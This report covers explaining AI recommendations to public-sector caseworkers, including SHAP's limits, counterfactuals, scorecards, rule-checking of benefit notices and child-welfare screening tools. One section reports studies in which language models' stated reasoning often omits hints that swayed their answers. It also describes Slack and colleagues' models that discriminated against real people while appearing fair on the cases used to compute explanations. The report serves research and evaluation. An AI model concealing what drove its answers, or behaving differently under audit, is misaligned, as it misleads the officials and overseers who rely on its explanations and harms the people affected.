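# Explaining AI recommendations to the public servants who act on them

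## The decision an official faces and the explanations on offer

Public agencies increasingly give their staff AI recommendations about the person or claim they are handling. Employment offices use AI to estimate who will struggle to find work, child welfare agencies use it to score reports of neglect, and benefits offices use it to draft answers to questions about eligibility. An official usually still makes the decision. "Recommendation" here means any AI output that the official may accept, change or reject, whether a score, category, flag, draft or answer.

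*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) traces employment services' use of such tools to the United States in the 1990s and, citing 2019 OECD figures, reports that roughly a third of OECD countries have them. The aim is usually to prevent long-term unemployment (more than one year, as defined in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, 2021) by identifying people at risk early and offering them help. Some services let the caseworker, the front-line official who handles individual cases, decide who is at risk. Others apply fixed rules, such as a minimum time out of work, or use a statistical model that learns from old records. Caseworkers can read a rule or argue with a colleague, but they can do neither with a model that combines dozens of inputs. Explainable AI is a research field that tries to make such models understandable. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe,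 Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) criticizes most of its methods for being designed around a loose goal such as transparency rather than a particular user or decision.

### One recommendation, four additions

This case is invented, though its parts resemble real systems. A counsellor at a public employment office is registering a 47-year-old woman who has just lost her job as a warehouse supervisor. He enters her details, and the screen shows the rating "high risk of long-term unemployment". If he keeps the rating, she gets one of the office's few places on an intensive support programme. If he changes it, she looks for work mostly on her own. The appointment lasts twenty minutes.

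Suppose the office could add one thing to that screen:

- **Inputs.** The six that most raised the score: her age, her earlier spells of unemployment, the length of the last one, a job that ended by mutual agreement, a search limited to part-time work, and the unemployment rate in her postcode.
- **Past errors.** Of every 100 claimants with a similar age and work history who received this rating, 38 found work within the year.
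- **Missing facts.** The model had no data on job offers, on training since her last registration, on her health, or on how long she herself expects to be out of work.
- **The rule.** A paragraph of the office's guidelines sends claimants with a high rating to the programme, unless they will start work or study within 90 days.

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment that used a very similar list of inputs. One group of counsellors at a public employment service in the European Union saw the six inputs that had most raised a high rating, and could then keep the rating or replace it with their own. The invented counsellor can check such a list for mistakes. If the woman says that her contract simply ran out, the fourth input is wrong, and he can correct it and run the model again, as Rambjer reports that Swedish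 caseworkers can. The list may also hint at what help she needs. If it shows that she is looking only for part-time work, for example, he can ask her about hours. But it will rarely give him a reason to doubt the rating, because every claimant with a high rating has six inputs that raised it, including those who will be back at work in a month.

The official can use the error figure to decide how much contrary evidence to require. With 38 misses in 100, a second job interview next week might be enough to change the rating; with 3 in 100, he would want to see a signed contract. He cannot tell from the figure whether this woman is one of the 38. A tool with a high error rate can still be useful. Amarasinghe and colleagues imagine a model that picks homes to inspect for lead in a city where 5% of homes have a lead hazard. If 30% of its picks have one, inspectors find six times as many hazards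 as they would by choosing the same number of homes at random, even though 70% of the picks are wrong.

A good deal hangs on the word "similar". Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in the public sector*, report figures for the tool that the Swedish employment service used to assess who needs support. Its accuracy was 66% for jobseekers aged 50 or younger, 68% for women, 64% for people without disabilities and 56% for youth. A 47-year-old woman without a disability belongs to the first three groups at once, and none of those figures is quite the one her counsellor needs, which is the share of ratings like hers that proved wrong. A single overall figure is worse. The Swedish tool was right 68% of the time against 57% for random assignment, which sounds respectable until one learns that a rule declaring every jobseeker in need of support would have scored 82%, because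 most of them did not find work within the six months that counted. (The agency had also set its thresholds to fit budgets and volume targets, so accuracy was never the only aim.)

Of the four additions, a note of missing facts makes the most use of the caseworker, because it gives him questions to ask. Some evidence suggests the answers matter. When the Danish employment service trained a model on registry data and jobseekers' answers to questions, the strongest predictor was the jobseeker's own estimate of how long unemployment would last, according to Berman and colleagues; the Swedish tool did not use it. *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) found that counsellors in Flanders appeared to hold valuable private information about the people they advised. But when the Swedish agency added caseworkers' ratings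 of motivation, social competence and work competence to a simpler model, its predictions did not improve. A useful note would therefore name facts that are absent from the data and likely to change the outcome, such as a job offer.

The guideline sets out what should follow from a high rating, and it gives the counsellor an exception to check and something to cite if the woman objects. It doesn't support the rating itself, because no rule determines whether she is likely to be unemployed in a year. When an AI answers a policy question, however, the policy document is the evidence for the answer, and an official can open it and see whether the answer is right.

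### What counts as following it wrongly

The list of six inputs is a *technical explanation*, an account of how a model produced its output. It comes from *feature attribution*, a family of methods that divide a model's output among its inputs and give each a positive or negative share. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory to divide the output. A list like this is *faithful* to the degree that it describes what drove the output. A *decision explanation* is information that helps an official tell whether to follow a recommendation in a particular case. The two kinds of explanation differ more in use than in content. The list is also a decision explanation if it exposes a wrong entry in the woman's file, but even a perfectly faithful list isn't one if it doesn't help the counsellor tell whether to follow the recommendation.

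Four more terms describe what he does next. *Overreliance* is following a wrong recommendation, as he would if he kept the high rating when she would have found work within weeks. *Underreliance* is rejecting a correct one, as he would if he lowered the rating and she was still unemployed fourteen months later. An *override* is replacing the rating with his own judgment, whether or not his judgment is better. *Automation bias* is a tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. He would show it if he heard that her old employer had promised to rehire her in the spring, but kept the rating only because it was on the screen.

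Overreliance and automation bias often occur together, but they are different. A counsellor may ask every sensible question, hear nothing against the rating and keep it. If the woman then finds a job, he has overrelied, even though he did nothing wrong. Studies that measure overreliance include such cases along with careless ones.

Rambjer separates two questions that a profiling tool treats as one, namely who is at risk of long-term unemployment and who would gain from a programme. A claimant may be at high risk and gain nothing from interview coaching, in which case the prediction is right but the placement is a waste. Once the woman is on the programme, the prediction also becomes hard to check. If she finds work in five months, her record alone cannot show whether the rating was too pessimistic or the programme worked.

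### Whose question is it?

The counsellor has to decide whether the recommendation is right for this woman today. His supervisor, reading the file afterwards, has to judge whether the decision was sound given what he knew at the time. For that, the supervisor needs a record of the rating, whatever accompanied it on the screen, what the claimant said, and why the counsellor kept or changed the rating. Real systems often provide only part of this record. One Swedish agency required caseworkers to enter a reason whenever they departed from one type of recommendation, and Rambjer found 3,161 of these recorded reasons. When an agency asks for reasons only from caseworkers who disagree with a recommendation, a supervisor has little information about why someone wrongly agreed with one.

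The office manager must decide whether to use the system at all, and for which cases. An explanation of one claimant's score cannot settle that. The manager needs error rates by group, the consequences of each kind of mistake, and above all a comparison between counsellors who have the tool and counsellors who do not. That comparison is easy to leave out; Berman and colleagues found no direct evaluation of whether the Swedish tool improved caseworkers' decisions, only an indirect and inconclusive one. Managers seem to see their needs in roughly the same way. For *Elucidating a ‘black-box’ transcends explaining the algorithm*, Rajiv (2023) interviewed sixteen people in two Dutch national agencies, and four of the five managers thought the exact workings of a model were not very important. They asked about its impact, its biases and the origin of its data.

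Developers and the citizens affected by a decision also want explanations, and much of the research has had them in mind. A developer uses explanations to debug the model. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of a police department's system for predicting which officers are at risk of misconduct. If a model trained on past incidents relies heavily on the status of a case file, and that status reflects a ruling made long after the incident, information from the future has leaked into the training data. A list of influential inputs is a good way to catch this. A citizen wants to know whether the agency had its facts right and what she could change, so it is of some use to tell her that she would need to owe less money, but not that she would need to be ten years younger.

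One explanation will not serve all five. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a partly self-driving car. The driver needs to know that the car has not recognised the cyclist ahead and that she must brake. An engineer investigating a crash needs a detailed account of how every subsystem works, which the driver would not have time to read before hitting the cyclist.

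### The kinds of system involved

*Risk scores*, such as the counsellor's rating, estimate the chance of a future event. Another example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, which rates a family's risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a "glass-box" system because an expert can inspect the weight its formula gives each variable. The Swedish employment tool is a neural network. Even experts cannot usefully read its learned logic, so any list of its main factors is an approximation made afterwards.

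*Fraud flags* mark a claim for investigation. They concern something that has already happened, so an investigator can often find out whether a flag was right. If a claim is neither flagged nor checked, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent.

*Triage* tools rank cases for a limited number of places. Amarasinghe and colleagues mention a mental health service with the staff to reach 200 people at a time and a housing department able to inspect about 300 buildings a month. To judge whether a recommendation is right, an official has to decide whether this case should come before the next one on the list, and they cannot decide that from an explanation of one score in isolation.

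*Language-model assistants* generate text, such as an answer to a policy question, a summary of a file, or a draft letter. That text can be wrong. New York City's MyCity chatbot, built for business owners rather than officials, wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Rystrøm and colleagues describe a further problem, specific to these systems. When asked, a language model will give a fluent reason for its answer, but nothing guarantees that the reason reflects what produced the answer. Writing a good draft is also not the same as making a decision. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) concludes that language models alone cannot replicate how child welfare caseworkers decide, which is through repeated rounds of discussion under real uncertainty.

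These differences matter when reading the evidence because researchers often blur them. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 influential papers on AI in government and judged that 41% drew broader conclusions than the systems they studied could support.

### How officials differ from other users

When the counsellor follows a bad recommendation, someone else bears the consequences, and the counsellor learns of the mistake later and must account for it to others, unlike a driver who follows a navigation app into a traffic jam.

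First, the counsellor has to give reasons, because administrative law in most democracies requires agencies to explain consequential decisions to the people affected. An explanation that satisfies him may still be of no use when he has to explain the decision to them. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers who deal with customers, uses the term "explainer-of-record" for a worker who must answer for an AI decision they did not make. Swedish caseworkers have come close to that position even though they formally make the decisions. Berman and colleagues describe an agency that generated the wording of each decision automatically and instructed caseworkers not to change it. In one example, the text listed four factors, including length of unemployment and city of residence, with no indication of which way any of them counted.

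His discretion is also limited. Swedish guidelines told caseworkers primarily to follow the tool, and a caseworker needed a committee's approval to give job-search assistance to someone the tool had not recommended for it. An explanation that reveals a mistake is of little use to an official who is not allowed to correct it, or who can do so only by writing to a committee while the next claimant waits.

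Officials also have little time. During the pilot that Wan and colleagues studied, the six job centres took in about 45,000 registrations. If the 156 counsellors in the experiment had handled them all, each would have had nearly 290 in about nine months. Reading anything an office adds to the screen takes time from the interview, where counsellors can learn the missing facts.

A counsellor seldom learns whether he was right. The counsellors in that experiment received no feedback on the accuracy of their judgments. Jobseekers in Sweden have no personal caseworker and may meet a different one at each appointment, and those who enter a programme move to another office. The agency's records are also incomplete. Rambjer cites an internal check in which 20 to 25% of case files noted a job or course of study that had never been entered in the register. A counsellor may know no more about the tool's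 errors after five years of using it than he did in his first month, unless someone collects the outcomes and shows them to him.

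## What technical explanations say and what a decision needs

To simplify, suppose the office's model used only two facts about the warehouse supervisor, her earlier spells of unemployment (A) and her age (B), and put her chance of long-term unemployment at 0.70. Feature attribution, the calculation behind the counsellor's list of inputs, divides that score between A and B.

### Dividing one score between two inputs

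Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the score as the payoff. It requires a score for every combination of known inputs, and Lundberg and Lee define this as the average score among people who share the known values. In this invented case, the average score is 0.30 among all claimants, 0.50 among those with her history of unemployment (A alone), 0.40 among those of her age (B alone), and 0.70 among those who match her on both.

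Now add the inputs one at a time. If A comes first, it raises the score from 0.30 to 0.50, and B then adds another 0.20. If B comes first, it adds only 0.10, and A then adds 0.30. SHAP averages over the two orders:

- A receives (0.20 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.25
- B receives (0.20 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.15

Together they make 0.40, which is exactly the gap between her score and the average. For a model with n inputs, the share of input i is

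φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the score when only the inputs in the set S are known, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only additive division that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the score, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. The number of sets grows quickly. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, used an employment model with 95 inputs, which gives about 4 × 10²⁸ of them, so software has to use shortcuts that suit the type of model or estimate the shares from samples.

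All of this is about how the score is divided. The formula has no term for what happens to the woman, so her shares would still be 0.25 and 0.15 if she started a new job next month. A model trained on randomly shuffled outcomes would also produce shares that add up.

The shares also don't identify causes. Claimants with earlier spells of unemployment may do worse because employers avoid them or because they live where there is little work, but the share for A is 0.25 either way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) says that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference group, and that these become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and the data satisfy even more rarely. A fact outside the data, such as a job offer, gets no share, not even a zero.

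The shares can also mislead about the model itself. Suppose the counsellor suspects that the record of earlier spells is wrong and wants to know how much the score depends on it. Without A, the score falls to 0.40, a drop of 0.30, although A's share was 0.25. A second model that gave 0.55 for A alone and 0.45 for B alone would produce the same two shares, but removing A would lower its score by 0.25. He cannot tell from the list which model he has. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers any method, such as SHAP, whose shares add up to the score and whose shares for a sum of two models are the sums of the separate shares. For moderately rich classes of model, including neural networks, such a method can be no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. The theorem shows that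 this can happen, but not that it usually does. They advise defining what the user wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For the counsellor, that means changing the entry and looking at the new score.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the ranking can also be wrong. The paper defines an input as relevant if it appears in at least one minimal rule that is enough to explain the output. It shows that, for yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs, Shapley values can rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one. Someone who rejects that definition of relevance can reject the conclusion, but a counsellor who reads down a list from the top probably assumes something like it.

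### The comparison group and the duplicate input

The shares depend on the average used as the starting point, which in the example was the average of all claimants. Suppose the software compared the woman only with claimants of her own age. The starting point is now 0.40, and age explains nothing because everyone in the comparison is the same age. A receives 0.30 and B receives zero. Both lists are correct, since one explains why she scores higher than claimants in general and the other why she scores higher than claimants of 47. But a counsellor who sees "age: no effect" without the comparison group will draw the wrong conclusion about the model. Wan and colleagues add that even the correct baseline is hard to use, because an average over the whole training population may not resemble any claimant the counsellor has met.

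Correlated inputs cause a different problem, for which Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give a neat derivation. Add to the model a third input, C, that merely duplicates B, as an age band might duplicate an age. (The data in Wan and colleagues' experiment did contain both ages and age bands.) Every score stays the same, because C adds no information. The shares are now

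- A: ⅓ × 0.20 + ⅔ × 0.30 = 0.267
- B and C, each: ⅓ × 0.10 + ⅙ × 0.20 = 0.067

Age has fallen from 0.15 to 0.067 on each of two lines, and their total, 0.133, is still lower than before. On a screen with room for six inputs, a drop like that could push age off the list. Wan and colleagues point out that this can hide a legally protected characteristic behind inputs that depend on it, and Kumar and colleagues note that two fairness audits of effectively the same function would produce different numbers.

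No technical setting removes the difficulty. If the software averages over people who really share the known values, as in the definition above, an input that the model ignores can receive a share because it is correlated with one that the model uses. If the software instead varies each input independently, it has to score people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years of work experience, and the model's output for them is more or less arbitrary. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues (2020) exploited this by building models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the impossible cases used to calculate the explanation, which made the explanation look fair.

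Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. They also cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. An agency can easily report its assumptions to an auditor, but a counsellor with twenty minutes has little use for them, so somebody has to choose them before he sees the screen.

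### Mistaking the model for the claimant

Even a list with a sensible baseline and no duplicates is easy to misread. Wan and colleagues give the example of a high rating explained partly by the person being in the "56+" age group. Being in that group caused the algorithm to produce a high rating, but a reader can easily take this to mean that it causes long unemployment. That may or may not be true, and the calculation did not test it.

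"High risk because of age" encourages the mistake because it has the same grammar as "late because of the train", which states a cause. A counsellor who already believes that employers avoid older workers will take it as support for that belief. In the field experiment behind this example, counsellors who saw the list became relatively more confident when it matched what they already seemed to believe. But the model may have learned the association from past decisions by counsellors with the same belief, in which case the list gives no independent support.

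Wan and colleagues suggest teaching officials the algorithm's general principles and shortcomings, telling them explicitly not to read explanations as causal, and showing them claimants' characteristics and later outcomes together. The outcome records seem the most promising. With outcomes for claimants over 56, the counsellor could check whether the rating tends to be right for them, while being warned about causal readings gives him a reason to distrust an inference but no way to test the rating.

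### Counterfactuals and scorecards

A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest change in the data that would have produced a different output. Suppose the office calls any score of 0.60 or more "high", and the model would give the same woman 0.45 if her file showed no earlier spells of unemployment. The screen could then read, "With no earlier spells on file, this rating would not be high." Unlike a SHAP share, this can be exactly true of the model, and anyone can confirm it by running the model again. It also points the counsellor to an entry that the rating depends on. If she tells him that the "spell" was parental leave, he has good reason to change the rating.

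If the entry is correct, he is no closer to a decision. The model might also lower her score if her entry said she was looking for full-time work, but that doesn't mean looking for it would get her a job sooner. Amarasinghe and colleagues observe that when an agency ranks people for a fixed number of places, the change to explain may be a person dropping off the list, which depends on everyone else's scores as well as her own.

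A scorecard needs no separate explanation. It might give every claimant 30 points, add 20 for earlier spells of unemployment and 10 for being over 45. The official can redo the sum by hand and notice that someone has typed 7 spells instead of 1. This version gives the woman 60 points, while the earlier model gave her 0.70, because addition leaves out the extra 0.10 that the model gave when both inputs were present. The designer can add a line for the combination, but a card with many such lines is no longer simple.

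*Stop explaining black box machine learning models* (Rudin, 2019) makes the best-known case for models of this kind. Rudin argues that an explanation added afterwards must sometimes be wrong about what a complicated model does, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself. She also argues that for tabular data with meaningful inputs, the complicated model is often no more accurate than a simpler one. One of her examples is a short set of rules, using only age, sex and number of earlier offences, that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts.

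The argument about faithfulness is sound, but the one about accuracy is a generalisation that an agency can test by training both kinds of model on its own records. Amarasinghe and colleagues recommend doing this and testing the models on later data. They warn that simple models need carefully prepared inputs, which can take a lot of work when the records come from jails, ambulances and clinics.

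*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) challenges the common assumption that people understand simple models better. On two public-policy problems, the researchers measured whether people could anticipate a model's output and identify its most important input, and asked how well they felt they understood it. Interpretable models did no better than black boxes. The researchers suggest that interpretable models may have their own weaknesses as explanations, and that more information about a model may confuse its users. Rudin's point about faithfulness still holds, since a scorecard is a complete account of itself even if people misread it. But an agency cannot assume that its staff will understand a scorecard. Even if the counsellor can anticipate the output perfectly and name the most important input, he may still have no idea whether this rating is wrong,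 which is what he most needs to know.

### Checking a notice against the rules

An explanation can do more when a written rule determines the answer. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) describes a system that checks the reasons given in notices from CalFresh, California's food-benefit programme. A language model translates the state's regulations into logical rules, each with a citation to its source, and then translates the reason in the notice into the same vocabulary. The researchers' software extracts the facts from the record of an appeal hearing. A solver, a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true together, then looks for a contradiction. If it finds one, it returns a small set of rules responsible for the conflict.

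In the researchers' main example, San Diego County ended a man's benefits because his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, for a total of $2,678.41 against a limit of $2,082. The solver found the county's notice consistent with the rule. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the reason, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the regulation on gross income.

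They tested 50 cases in this way, ten for each of five subjects, once with the original outcome and once with the outcome reversed. The solver classified every pair correctly for income, residency, citizenship and resources, and reached 90% for student status. They report an overall accuracy of 97.7%. Finding the relevant rule was harder. The system's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed rules and irrelevant ones, was 0.83 for citizenship but only 0.51 for income.

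These results come from an easy version of the problem. The researchers made every faulty notice by reversing a decision, and they used only cases that rested on a single provision. Real notices can also be wrong because of a missing exception, an outdated threshold or a discretionary judgment that no formal rule captures. The system also takes the facts as given. The hearing record in the San Diego case lists two income limits, $1,354 and $2,082, depending on the household's status. The man's income exceeded both, but for someone with $1,700 a month the decision would depend on which limit applied, and a solver given the wrong one would approve an incorrect notice.

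In his complaint, the man did not dispute the amounts but said he had been told that unemployment benefits would not count as income. Under the regulations, they do count, so a notice that listed the two sums and cited that rule would have answered him. The one-sentence notice did not answer him, yet it passed the solver's check. An explanation must at least be consistent with the law, but an official or claimant who wants to check a decision also needs the facts to which the agency applied the rule.

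### When a language model explains itself

A language model can produce a rule, a set of facts and a chain of reasoning in a few seconds, all in good prose. To test whether such an account is faithful, researchers ask a multiple-choice question once normally and once with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favours it. If the answer switches to match the hint, the hint influenced it, and a faithful account should mention that. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

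*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 openly available models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and training method and model family predicted them better than size did. A simpler keyword count found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of cases in their intermediate reasoning, which many products hide or collapse, but in about 28.6% of cases in the answer text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) breaks this gap down by type of hint. Reasoning and answer diverged most often for hints that appealed to consistency (72.2%) and least often for hints that appealed to the user's apparent opinion (38.7%), though one DeepSeek model left the latter kind out of its answers in 80 of 82 cases.

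The exact rates call for some caution. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Multiple-choice questions with planted clues also differ from benefits work. Still, a caseworker who types "She isn't eligible because she's a student, is she?" has unintentionally given a hint. The reply may agree with her and cite a regulation, with no sign that her wording influenced the answer.

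A different test gives a more favourable result. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models short descriptions of patients, employees and others, asked for a yes-or-no judgment with an explanation, and then had five other models predict the first model's answer to a slightly different description. They measured the result as

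gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it, they would have gained 4 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 20% of the possible improvement. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one such explanation, GPT-5.2 said it would let a car continue towards four men, sparing four women, because it followed the principle of not taking active measures, but when the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

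Explanations seem to help people as well. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed participants a yes-or-no question, a model's answer and a modified version of the question. Participants predicted the model's answer to the modified question better when they had also seen its explanation of the first answer. With language models as judges, the gain was about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one, which needed the explanations less.

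All these experiments measure whether the reader can tell what the model would do. That is useful to a manager who must decide which questions staff may put to an assistant. The caseworker has a different problem, because she can predict with complete confidence that the assistant would call every student ineligible and be no closer to knowing whether this student is. What helps her is a claim she can check. An unfaithful explanation that happens to quote the right exception to the student rule is more use to her than a faithful one that amounts to "this looked like the other refusals". (Whether staff actually open the sources they are given is a question for trials with real assistants.)

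### Why more acceptance can leave accuracy unchanged

The effect of an explanation on decisions depends on two rates: how often officials follow right advice and how often they override wrong advice. For a yes-or-no decision, where overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one,

final accuracy = (AI accuracy × share of right advice followed) + (AI error rate × share of wrong advice overridden)

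If an AI system is right 80% of the time, and officials follow 90% of its right advice and override 40% of its wrong advice, their final accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80%. They accept 84% of all recommendations, made up of 72% that are right and 12% that are wrong. The table adds two hypothetical explanations, one that makes the advice more persuasive and one that helps officials notice mistakes.

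| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Recommendations accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 90% | 40% | 84% | 80% |
| Persuasive explanation | 95% | 20% | 92% | 80% |
| Explanation that exposes mistakes | 90% | 60% | 80% | 84% |

In a thousand cases, the persuasive explanation leads officials to accept 80 recommendations they would otherwise have rejected, of which 40 are correct and 40 are wrong. The office makes as many mistakes as before, although a survey would probably find that staff trusted the system more, and the usage log would show fewer overrides. The explanation that exposes mistakes lowers acceptance and raises accuracy, so an evaluator who looked only at acceptance would prefer the worse explanation.

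The first row also shows that officials' judgment changes which cases go wrong without reducing the number, since officials who accepted every recommendation would also be right 80% of the time. To improve on the system, they have to catch more wrong recommendations than they reject correct ones. This gets harder as the system improves. If it is right 95% of the time and officials still reject a tenth of its correct recommendations, they lose 95 correct decisions in a thousand. There are only 50 errors to catch, so they do worse than the system even if they catch every one.

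The formula counts all mistakes equally, but an agency should not. Wrongly refusing food benefits has very different consequences from wrongly granting them, and two offices with 80% accuracy may differ greatly in who their errors affect. With three ratings, such as low, medium and high, an official can also replace one wrong rating with another.

### Checking, evidence and other uses

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves the accuracy of the final decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's recommendation. In a maze, for example, finding the way out is slow, but if the AI system draws its proposed route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. They argue that most tasks don't allow this kind of check, whatever the method of explanation. They also distinguish between whether relying on advice turned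 out well and whether it was reasonable at the time.

The theory fits the cases in this section rather well. A caseworker given a cited rule and two sums of money can check an income decision in about a minute. A counsellor given a feature list can check the entries in the file but not the prediction, because the outcome won't be known for a year.

The word "only" is too strong, though. Suppose an office learns that its tool is wrong for 60% of claimants who have just finished a training course. If counsellors reverse the rating for all 200 such claimants, they will be right about 120 of them instead of 80, without verifying any of the cases. Fok and Weld could reply that an error rate does not explain a prediction. They would be right on the usual technical definition, but the error rate can still help an official decide when not to follow a prediction.

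Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, would drop the recommendation. He argues that people often fail to engage with recommendations and their explanations, partly because being given an answer first takes control away from them and does not match how they make decisions. His alternative, *evaluative AI*, shows evidence for and against each option and leaves the person to form and test a judgment. The counsellor's screen would no longer show "high risk". It might instead show that the woman's earlier unemployment counts towards intensive support, while her years as a supervisor and the vacancies at two nearby warehouses count against it.

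This removes the rating that a counsellor could anchor on, but it does not guarantee better evidence. If a designer sorts SHAP shares into a column of positives and a column of negatives, the counsellor gets the same facts about the model under a more persuasive heading, and a job offer that isn't in the data appears in neither column. Weighing two columns also takes longer than accepting a rating. Miller's paper is a proposal, and to test it an agency would have to compare final decisions, because the system no longer gives advice that officials could follow or override.

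Both proposals concern whether to accept a judgment, but explanations have other uses. Amarasinghe and colleagues list five in public policy: debugging a model, building enough trust for an agency to adopt it, deciding whether to intervene in a case, choosing the intervention, and helping the affected person contest or change the outcome. In their 2020 review, they found some evidence that existing methods helped with debugging and with contesting or changing outcomes. They rated the methods only as potentially applicable to the other three uses, and they found no well-designed study with real users that confirmed a benefit for any of the five.

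The arithmetic above is a reason to be wary of trust as a goal, because an explanation can raise trust without improving a single decision. Explanations can also fall short when someone has to choose an intervention. In Amarasinghe and colleagues' police example, the explanation of one officer's risk score points to the type of calls he has attended, and his superiors find that dispatchers have regularly sent him to high-stress situations. They might move him to quieter duties. That idea is worth investigating, but the explanation does not show that quieter duties would prevent misconduct. Amarasinghe and colleagues say that such explanations are not truly causal and that experts must supply the causal link.

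They doubt that feature attribution alone is enough for deciding whether to intervene. The official may also need to know how the case compares with the model's training data, how the model behaves on similar cases, and which factors it relied on in those cases. To answer the second question usefully, the office would have to show the counsellor earlier claimants like the woman in front of him, with the ratings they received and how long each took to find work.

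## What caseworkers ask for in interviews, observation and design studies

Researchers in Colorado designed a display of similar past cases for child welfare screeners, the staff who decide which reports of abuse to investigate. The screeners did not want to see it while deciding. They said they were supposed to avoid judging a case by its similarity to earlier ones, because that can lead to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies.

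Researchers have studied what officials want from an explanation by interviewing them, watching them work, and letting them design or try out displays. The most detailed studies concern two American child welfare agencies, and smaller ones concern employment services in Denmark and Estonia.

### The Allegheny score

When a teacher or relative reports suspected abuse to the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener takes the details, looks up the family's records and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool, which the county has used since 2016, draws on hundreds of inputs from administrative databases. Its score from 1 to 20 estimates the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years, not the chance that someone is hurting the child now.

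The screener then recommends whether to "screen in" the report (send it for investigation), and a supervisor makes the final decision. A report that scores 18 or more must be screened in unless the supervisor follows an override procedure and records the reasons. Other agencies have looked to Allegheny as a model. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) cites a 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey that found 11 states using predictive analytics in child welfare.

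*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) found that the tool showed staff either a number or a message that screening in was mandatory, without explaining how it had produced either. The researchers spent about 37 hours in the office over two visits and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. They also observed a small sample of real cases, watching the screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool, and two of the supervisors make 14 decisions.

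### Guessing at the reasons

Most of these workers had used the tool for years but knew very little about it. One screener asked the interviewer which inputs the tool used. The county had published technical documents about the tool online but told its staff little, because the designers worried that workers who understood the inputs would adjust them to get the score they wanted.

The staff tried to work out for themselves how the tool produced its scores. They placed informal bets on what a score would be. They ran the tool with a family member left out, then with that person included, and compared the results. When a score surprised them, they discussed it with colleagues sitting nearby, although each case officially belonged to one screener and one supervisor.

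Many of the workers' guesses about the score were right, including that repeated referrals and younger children raised it. They also believed that reports with more people in them scored higher. This was true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but more children lowered the score. One supervisor thought that receiving public assistance helped drive high scores, although the tool had stopped using welfare records in 2018. A screener told the researchers that the allegations made no difference, then reran an old truancy case with new allegations of neglect and substance abuse and watched the score rise. Another supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. Unexplained changes like this can lead people to ignore a tool.

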